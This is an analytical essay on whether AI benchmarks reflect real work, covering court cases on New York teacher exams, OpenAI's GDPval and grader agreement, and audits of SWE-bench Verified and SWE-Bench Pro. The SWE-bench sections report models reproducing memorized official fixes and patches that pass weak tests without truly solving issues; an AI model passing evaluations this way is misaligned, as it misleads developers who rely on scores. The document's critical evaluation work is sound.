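The sliding scale answers the objection fairly well. The case against content evidence for traits was that long inferences are risky, which is true even if there is no exact point at which an inference becomes long. But the scale leaves a lot of room for argument, and test-makers can exploit this by describing a trait in words that make it sound like a skill. Newman accepted "the ability to apply general principles to specific facts" as a skill concrete enough for content evidence, while admitting that it was relatively abstract and relevant to many jobs. An AI developer could describe a reasoning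 benchmark in almost the same words.

### Three exams for New York teachers

In 1996, Black and Latino applicants for teaching jobs sued over a New York teaching exam, and the case was still going 19 years later. The exam, the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST), covered science and mathematics, history, the arts and humanities, and writing. Applicants took separate exams on teaching skills and on the subjects they planned to teach. New York State could therefore justify the LAST only by showing that every teacher, from kindergarten to high school physics, needs a common body of general knowledge.

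The first version was in use from 1993 to 2004. A trial judge upheld it in 2003 after more than eight weeks of hearings, but the appeals court found that the judge should have applied the five requirements from the police case. District Judge Kimba Wood applied them in 2012, and the first version failed.

By then the state had replaced the exam with a second version, and the court appointed James Outtz as a neutral expert to study the new version. Outtz concluded that nobody had properly shown it to be job-related. Chad Buckendahl, an expert for the city's Board of Education, concluded that the validation was sound. In June 2015, the court sided with Outtz (Wood, 2015, *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al*).

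The problem began in 1988, when a state task force decided that all teachers should have a basic understanding of the liberal arts. The exam's designers assumed this was right, and had no adequate way to find out which areas of the liberal arts a competent teacher must understand, or in what depth. Expert reviewers could therefore have agreed that a question about poetry was a good liberal arts question without anyone showing that a mathematics teacher needs to be able to answer it. Wood accepted that all teachers might well need some such knowledge, but held that the designers had to establish this and that a court could not rely on intuition alone.

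In August 2015 Wood ruled on the Academic Literacy Skills Test, which had replaced the LAST the year before. The applicants argued that it discriminated for the same reasons as the earlier exams, but Wood disagreed, Courthouse News reported. The new exam's designers had started from the state's published standards for what teachers have to teach, including the Common Core, and derived the necessary reading and writing skills from those. This gave the experts an account of the work to compare the questions with. But it is weaker evidence of what teachers need than watching them at work or measuring how well their pupils learn, because the designers relied on official documents, which describe the job as the state wants it done.

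Both rulings depended on how the designers chose the content. That makes sense because judges are not experts in testing and can follow a procedure more easily than they can assess a question. But a good procedure is only indirect evidence about a test. Outtz and Buckendahl disagreed about whether the second LAST had been validated properly, and neither opinion could show whether people who passed it taught better than those who failed.

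Wood also called the distinction between content and constructs "poorly drawn" because both kinds of test measure abilities and skills. In Wood's reading, the sliding scale runs from abilities that every job uses, such as general intelligence, to abilities that only one job uses, such as hitting a 95-mile-an-hour fastball. This differs somewhat from a scale that runs from concrete to abstract. Typing is concrete, but people type in thousands of different jobs. Very few jobs involve deciding whether a patient can survive an operation, yet that decision takes judgment that nobody could confirm by reading a test question. How far to trust expert analysis of a benchmark depends more on the distance between the question and the work than on how many kinds of work use the ability.

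Another case concerned whether an employer can rely on a job analysis done elsewhere. According to IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, the city of Buffalo defended its exams for fire lieutenants with a job analysis from other cities in New York State. The applicants who sued called it a guess by other cities and pointed out that Buffalo was much larger. The trial judge nevertheless accepted content evidence as suitable and considered how consistent the findings were across the cities. If lieutenants do much the same work everywhere, an analysis from some cities should largely apply to another. Benchmark authors who borrow a list of laboratory skills from one kind of laboratory would need a similar argument before making claims about another kind.

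### The legal position in December 2026

The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines, for reasons that have little to do with how well expert analysis works. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion calling the Guidelines unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid being sued, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam. The department had to choose between risking a lawsuit and denying promotions to the people who had earned them.

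In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, unequal results should lead to liability only if they point strongly to intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a test is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related from the start. The Office also finds the paperwork excessive, since the Guidelines list 19 "essential" items of documentation for a content study, 25 for a construct study and 34 for a criterion study. Newman raised a related concern in 1980, warning that rigid use of technical principles would rule out tests for all but the most mundane tasks.

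Supporters of disparate impact start from the reasoning in *Griggs* that a requirement unrelated to the work can shut people out whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court read Title VII as aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and Congress later put the rule into the statute. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out that an agency cannot repeal a statute, and that the Justice Department's opinion is the executive branch's position, not a court ruling. Workers can still sue, and 14 state attorneys general have issued joint guidance saying disparate impact remains enforceable.

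In July, the government's personnel office, OPM (2026), removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules through an interim rule that took effect immediately, with a 60-day comment period. The Labor Department's version of the Guidelines ended on 26 October. The EEOC's version is the one that matters for private employers. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on 16 October the agency sent the White House, for review, a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version, which probably include section 14C. The EEOC had planned to finish in November and have the rule take effect in January 2027. News outlets had not reported its publication by 5 December 2026, so the Guidelines appear to remain in place for private employers.

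The dispute is about how much an employer must prove and what should follow from unequal results. It doesn't change what experts can learn from a test's questions. Under the lower standard, an employer can win a case over a general aptitude test without anyone having found out whether the test picks better workers. The Office of Legal Counsel does not argue that reading the questions could settle that. OPM still requires federal agencies to base their hiring practices on a sound job analysis. According to the National Law Review, after the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, courts may still treat their validation principles as persuasive.

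## GDPval: professionals write and rate samples of their own work

US employers who defend a hiring test by its content must start by analyzing the job. Few AI benchmarks start this way, but OpenAI's GDPval does. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and people who have worked in those occupations wrote them. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance investigation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark as a measure of how well models do economically valuable work on a computer. The "GDP" in the name stands for gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces.

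### From the economy to a single task

OpenAI could not sample every kind of paid work, so it narrowed the field in four steps:

1. It kept the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%).
2. Within each sector it looked for occupations that are mostly digital, meaning that computer work makes up at least 60% of the occupation's tasks.
3. It took the five digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. Retail supplied only four, which made 44 in all, with combined pay of about $3 trillion a year.
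4. Experts wrote tasks based on their own past work, 30 for each occupation, and matched them to the tasks that O*NET lists.

O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists the tasks workers do in each occupation and, for most tasks, gives survey ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not, and they weighted each task by the average of its three ratings. An occupation with two digital tasks weighted 0.9 and 0.6 and one physical task weighted 0.8 would have a digital share of 1.5/2.3, or 65%, which is enough to qualify.

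These weights are not hours, so an occupation can qualify even if its workers spend most of the day away from a screen. Registered nurses and police supervisors both qualified. A language model, not a nurse, decided which nursing tasks are digital. The researchers checked the labels against an established economic classification of jobs and found that occupations with more digital tasks involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This supports the general ordering of occupations, but it can't show that nursing belongs above the 60% line.

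### The experts and their ratings

Task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to show a record of promotion and management responsibility, and pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and had at least five professionals for each occupation.

Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. A third reviewer sent it back to the writer until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for faults, but the writers could override the results.

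Experts rated the tasks on scales from 1 to 5. Human graders later scored models on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

| Average rating or time | Public subset (220 tasks) | Full set (1,320 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Overall quality | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| Difficulty | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Hours to complete (median) | 9.5 (5) | 8.6 (4) |

The experts used the middle of the scale for difficulty, so they were not giving high marks to everything. But at least half of all tasks got the maximum for representativeness, and reviewers had already sent the tasks back for revision until they approved of them. As with L2-Bench, nobody reports how the same people would have rated poor tasks.

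The experts also rated tasks one at a time, so their ratings could not reveal gaps in the set as a whole. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the public subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as analysing data, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. That share could hardly be much higher with five tasks per occupation, because the 1,470 tasks average about 33 per occupation.

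### What 71% agreement means

To score a model, professionals who had not written the task compared unlabeled work from the model and a human expert, then picked the better sample or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

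Two graders who looked at the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them chose a tie. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher for a weak model. If two graders each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time (its success rate in the study), they would agree on 78% of comparisons. The researchers did not correct for chance, saying that the usual statistics suit ordered scores less well, but they could have used weighted kappa or a version of Krippendorff's alpha made for ordered scores.

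Disagreement between graders also pulls win rates towards 50%. If every grader mistakenly picked the worse piece of work 18% of the time, two graders would agree about 70% of the time, close to the observed figure. A model whose work was truly better on 30% of tasks would then win 37% of comparisons (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18), and one whose work was better on 90% would win 76%. Adding more graders would make these win rates less variable but no closer to the true rates. Some of the disagreement is probably due to taste rather than error, however, and in those cases there may be no correct choice.

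OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's work was better. In another 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In most of the rest, they found it usable but weaker than the human's. The win rate counts all losses equally, regardless of how bad the model's work was.

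### Taking the context away

A GDPval prompt specifies what to produce and often where to find the data. The researchers tested how much this detail matters by cutting prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing, for example, the location of figures within a file, advice on how to approach the problem and details of the expected format. Professionals graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

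Samples of professionals' own work are better evidence than experts' opinions on whether the prompts seem realistic. When graders were asked for such opinions, they rated 89% of tasks as well specified, with about the clarity and detail they would expect in real life. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues write that in real jobs it often takes effort to find out what the task is. These can both be true, because a professional may recognise a clear brief as the kind they have after a couple of phone calls, and forget that making those calls is part of the work.

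The experiment tested one model from 2025 on an earlier version of the public tasks. Newer models may handle vague requests much better, but standard GDPval scores would not show the improvement.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other benchmarks, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, for the research group Epoch AI. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, made APEX-Agents. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index.

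| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Experts in 44 occupations devised them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers devised them to be hard for models | Freelancers had done them for paying clients |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much irrelevant material too | Only what the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
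| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In all three, a model gets one prompt, works alone and submits a result, whereas employees ask questions, get feedback halfway through and have to know their company's policies. Brand and Burnham conclude from these differences that even very high scores would not show that a model could take over an entire job. They expect professionals to delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

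The negative half of this argument is strong. A score gives little information about a skill the test doesn't require, and the experiment with shorter prompts shows that at least one model was worse at working out context than at following a full brief. The other half, that progress on the benchmarks will go along with real usefulness, is a plausible forecast, but the review has no data on usefulness at work.

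The realism of a tidy brief also depends on the job. Brand and Burnham point out that freelancers often get a short brief and a folder of files, so the Remote Labor Index loses less realism than GDPval by supplying only what the task needs. Its tasks are also real projects, for which clients paid $600 on average.

We can't attribute the gap between 74% and 4% to realism, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. The freelance projects take four times as long and mostly require video, animation or 3D models, which AI systems handled poorly at the time. The models had to work without standard programs such as Photoshop. All three scores are also ten months old, which is a long time at the current pace of progress.

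### Mapping tasks to kinds of work

Other researchers have tried to specify more exactly what work GDPval contains. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) grouped 8,372 O*NET task statements, by what the work does and what it produces, into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, inspection, advising and record-keeping. They suggest that benchmark developers report which of these activities a task represents, under what conditions, what the work has to produce, and which parts of that product the score covers.

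Hua and colleagues tried this on one GDPval task, in which the model plays a federal grant manager and has to create a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. They classify this as design. Using the tool to review actual applicants would be inspection, and filing the results would be record-keeping, but the task includes neither. A win is therefore evidence that a model can design a decent form, but gives little evidence about whether it can manage grants.

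Hua and colleagues separate two kinds of omission. Leaving out sign-off and archiving only limits what a reader may conclude, because the task does not require them and OpenAI never claimed to test them. But the prompt does require a tool that works for every type of applicant, so the lack of a check for this in the task's public scoring guide is a fault. The fault matters most for automated scoring, because human graders compare the whole documents and may notice the problem anyway.

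The analysis of this task is careful, but it covers one of 1,320 tasks, and the labels took some negotiation. Two authors coded the GDPval task and tasks from two other benchmarks, and fully agreed on 7 of 12 entries. After they clarified the definitions, a third author matched their agreed version on 10 of 12. One of the two partial mismatches was the activity label for the GDPval task.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks, from the 72,342 in 43 AI agent benchmarks, to O*NET's job families and work activities. GDPval covered 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 activities, the broadest range of any benchmark in the study, although it is one of the smaller ones.

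Across all the benchmarks, the tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. The researchers estimate that management is 88% digital, but it gets only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks, and legal work gets 0.3%. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but very few of the tasks do. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers choose tasks that are easy to specify and check. Their mapping supports the claim that benchmarks neglect certain work, but it can't show that models are bad at that work, since nobody has tested them on it.

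Counts of covered activities are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues found that 43 benchmarks together cover 35 of O*NET's 41 activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 benchmarks to the same list and finds that they cover only 24. It describes the other 17 as physical and managerial. Ten times as many benchmarks should not cover fewer activities, so much of the difference probably comes from how each team decided what counts as a match.

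One match can also be enough to mark an activity as covered. In the financial-services mapping, the benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Some of its biology may be useful to a nurse. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a task's relevance to some kind of work, which is all their mapping establishes, from its representativeness, meaning whether it has the scope, context and complexity of that work in practice.

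*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) makes the problem easier to see by giving a score for each occupation next to the share of its activities that the questions cover. Models score 0.88 on questions about an economist's work, but these questions cover only 2 of the 10 relevant activities. Readers who see both figures are unlikely to conclude that a model can do 88% of an economist's job.

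Even a perfect map of the work would not settle how much each part of a job should count. GDPval favours occupations with high total pay. *JobBench* (2026) objects that choosing tasks by economic value frames AI as a replacement for people, and instead bases its tasks on surveys of what workers would like to delegate. Neither choice is wrong, but a model could do well under one and badly under the other.

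### Is a professional's task a fair sample of the job?

GDPval's claim to realism rests largely on its tasks having been written by professionals. An experienced lawyer's word that a task comes from legal practice is good evidence that it does, and an AI researcher is in no position to disagree. Whether 30 such tasks are a fair sample of the job depends on how they were chosen, and several factors pushed the choice in the same direction.

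A GDPval task had to involve a computer, end in a file or text that someone could grade, and contain everything a colleague would need to finish it. Automated screening flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work. This selection tends to leave out short jobs and talking to people, which make up much of an ordinary working day.

OpenAI told the task writers not to submit personal, confidential or proprietary information, and when reviewers found any, the writers replaced it with realistic fiction. This was clearly right, but made-up records may be cleaner than real ones, where, for example, two systems give different addresses for the same customer. GDPval also excluded work that depends on proprietary software, communication between people or a lot of tacit knowledge. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some tasks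 are based on "similarly constructed" work products rather than actual ones.

The professionals in GDPval had records of promotion and management responsibility, so they may remember the job as its senior members see it. Most were in the US, Britain or Canada. The reviewers came mainly from the same pool, and OpenAI chose people whose own tasks its researchers liked. The reviewers' approval is therefore less independent than five reviews per task suggests.

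**Pay.** Brand and Burnham worried that they did not know how OpenAI paid the writers. A later version of the GDPval paper gives a minimum of $40 an hour, with occasional bonuses for working faster, subject to quality checks. Hourly pay gives writers no reason to rush, but the bonuses favour tasks that are quick to write up over awkward cases with long histories. This is probably the smallest of the four problems, since bonuses were occasional and reviewers rejected poor work.

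Suppose that accountants spend half their time on self-contained documents and half on finding out what clients want, chasing missing records and settling disputes. If all 30 accounting tasks come from the first half, a score of 74% would cover only half of the job, even if experts rated every task 5 out of 5 for representativeness. This would also be true if there were 300 tasks written in the same way.

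A sampling plan could have reduced the problem. O*NET has ratings of how important and frequent most tasks are, and the researchers used them to decide which occupations count as digital. They could also have used them to decide how many GDPval tasks each part of an occupation should get. Instead, the experts wrote tasks from experience and matched them to O*NET afterwards. This can reveal missing parts of the job, but it doesn't ensure that each part gets a proportionate number of tasks.

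### OpenAI's reply

Patwardhan and colleagues concede much of this. They call the benchmark a limited first version, say that its tasks are more precisely specified than real ones, and list the kinds of work it excludes. They also warn against using the results to claim prematurely that AI can replace jobs, or to decide whom to hire or fire. But they argue that GDPval is far closer to real work than exam-style benchmarks are. Statistics on AI use and economic growth may take years to reflect a new technology, so a test of capabilities can give earlier evidence.

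That is a fair defence of the paper's main finding, which is about the quality of finished documents. It is a weaker defence of the claim that starting from GDP and O*NET makes the tasks representative. Starting there spread the tasks over many occupations, which GDPval does much better than most benchmarks, but within each occupation the sample is still limited to work that could be packaged as a task.

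OpenAI has since built a second version, GDPval v2, from longer workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects, which answers part of the criticism. But the new benchmark is internal, so outside experts cannot read and judge its tasks the way Hua and colleagues did with the grant manager's.

### Scores, and what they might be worth at work

The top score on the original GDPval rose from 47.6% in the first results to 74% in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. Scores on GDPval v2 are not comparable with scores on the original.

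The nearest thing to a claim about productivity is a calculation in the GDPval paper. It imagines a professional who has a model try the task, checks the result and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 - success rate) × human's time

A task in the public subset took a human 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's output took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed four or five minutes, and its success rate was 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 first, checks the output, and does the task by hand when the output fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With a success rate of 74% and the same checking time, the professional would be about 1.8 times as fast.

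The calculation usefully shows that checking soon becomes the main cost, but it isn't based on observing people do their jobs. The human times are the task writers' own estimates, which reviewers checked, and the checking times come from graders who were comparing documents for a study. The calculation may overstate the benefit of using the model, because it assumes that people can tell when the model has failed and leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that nobody catches. It may also understate the benefit, because professionals would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

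A direct measure would compare professionals in these occupations doing their normal work with and without a model. No workplace study from 2026 appears to have tested GDPval scores in this way. The Remote Labor Index comes closer than GDPval because its projects once had real clients, but those clients never received the models' work. The study would need several models with different GDPval scores, because testing only one could show whether that model helps accountants, but not whether a higher score means more help.

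## SWE-bench Verified: programmers screen each task, then maintainers judge the results

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public records of 12 open-source projects written in Python, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks specifically for that benchmark. Each SWE-bench task began as an issue, a report of a fault or a request for a change. It ended with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which was accepted, or "merged", by the project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the software. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

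A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the original fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits. A program then runs two groups of the project's own automatic tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they should show whether the patch breaks anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

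Grading solutions with a project's own tests takes little effort and looks objective, but the people who wrote the tests already knew which solution they were testing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they chose while discussing the pull request. A model that made the setting work would fail, as would almost any programmer who had seen only the report.

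### The screening in 2024

To weed out such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers rated each task independently. Before starting, they had to pass a test built from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled themselves. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set two main questions, each with a scale from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Is the issue specified well enough? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
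|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | Yes |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | Most would, but some unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | The issue is vague and ambiguous | Some perfectly reasonable ones may fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or broad, or look for something else |

OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings on each question, so a single 2 or 3 on either one removed the task. A report of any other major problem also removed it. By this rating rule, 38.3% of tasks had unclear issues and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct work. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

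Lawshe's method requires a majority to keep an item, whereas here a single developer could veto a task. Suppose each developer notices a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly sees one in 15% of sound tasks. If their errors are independent, three developers will catch 94% of the flawed tasks and throw out 39% of the sound ones. Losing those sound tasks is reasonable when there are plenty of others, and OpenAI accepted that its filter probably removed more tasks than necessary.

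Some evidence suggests that the screening worked. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's screened version. Part of that rise came from the new version's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The developers did not agree very well, though. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) used the ratings OpenAI published to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was a little over 0.2 for the clarity of issues and 0.41 for the tests. They then tried the same screening on 840 tasks from another collection. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 882 hours on it and never reached 0.67, the lowest value they considered acceptable. Their agreement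 about tests was highest in a week when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached one they knew little about. They concluded that screening on this scale needs people who work on each project. OpenAI's developers had time to familiarise themselves with the code but were not necessarily experts in it.

### What the screening missed

The first outside check was fairly reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading AI systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

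Eight months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of these tasks seriously flawed:

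- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, from the code checker pylint, asks for better diagrams, but its tests load a function called "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions. A patch that gives the function any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the issue. The pull request behind one task, from the mathematics library SymPy, fixed three faults. The model gets a description of one, and the tests cover all three.
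- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside information, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish between better models.

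Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fixes or details of some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Flawed tests make memorization a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the official solution can pass where a capable programmer would fail.

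The first screening surprisingly missed the narrow tests, even though its instructions described the fault in the pylint task, noting that tests often rely on a function name or error message missing from the issue. But the developers had just read the official solution and had to imagine other correct ones that nobody had written yet. By 2026, OpenAI had dozens of attempts at each task from a strong model, and repeated failures are a good clue to which tasks to recheck. The developers were probably also short of time. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the screening took 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes per rating. A task also stayed in if its tests seemed likely to reject only unusual solutions, which is hard to judge without knowing the project.

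Standards may have shifted too. Brand and Denain tried to be strict and still rejected only 35% of their hard tasks, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. The two samples differ, but all five systems had failed Brand and Denain's tasks, so their sample should, if anything, have contained more impossible tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting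 AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI has not published its task-by-task verdicts from either audit. This makes the audits harder to check than the 2024 screening.

When developers screened the tasks in 2024, they rated how likely the tests were to reject good patches, but not how likely the tests were to accept bad ones. They could mention that problem only under "other issues". *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 169 wrong patches that had counted as correct. Correcting the scores changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries.

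### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked experts to judge the models' patches instead of the tasks. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of the patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

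The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

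After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. The adjustment doesn't change the test score, because every human patch passes the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but satisfied the maintainers on only about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

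METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the high standards are the project's or that maintainer's.

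Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches that had passed:

1. The patch did not properly fix the problem.
2. It fixed the problem but broke other code.
3. The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Patches in the first two groups had functional faults that the tests missed. A patch in the third group may do everything the issue asked for, so it could pass even perfect tests of its behaviour. Claude 4 Opus produced many more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional ones for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

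METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where a valid patch had failed. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks o3 struggled with were unfair. The difference may arise because METR's sample was small and not random, or because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad. Maintainers may also expect contributors to know conventions that the task doesn't state. Nobody seems to have settled which explanation is right.

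METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because real contributors often have to supply tests. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't show how often maintainers would accept patches from the models available in December 2026.

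An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had suggested the same thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at much larger changes, but when METR's own staff read 15 of its pull requests, they found none ready to merge.

### A sound task and a relevant one

In 2024, the developers judged whether each task was sound, meaning that a competent programmer could tell what to do and would pass after doing it. Whether a task is relevant depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. For example, a well-made typing test is sound, but it wouldn't show who can program.

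Screening tasks for soundness can make a benchmark less relevant to real work. The developers were right to remove vague issues, which don't fairly test a model that cannot ask questions, but this left the benchmark, like GDPval, with clearer requests than people often get at work. Brand and Denain note that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects by itself. The developers' ratings support that conclusion, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers, but they don't show that its patches are ready to use, because nobody asked the developers to judge that.

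The maintainers' verdicts are much closer to a direct measure of usable work, although they too are opinions formed by reading. Maintainers can recognise clumsy code at a glance, but someone has to time a program to find out whether it runs faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects.

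Some newer benchmarks build both kinds of judgment into the scoring. For FrontierCode, which the AI coding company Cognition released in June 2026, more than 20 maintainers defined what would make a patch acceptable in their own projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours of work per task, compared with less than an hour and a half for three ratings in 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each patch earns points on a weighted list of criteria but gets zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition sells coding agents, so a check by maintainers who didn't help write the criteria would be more convincing.

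## Medical benchmarks: physicians' judgment and trials with patients and the public

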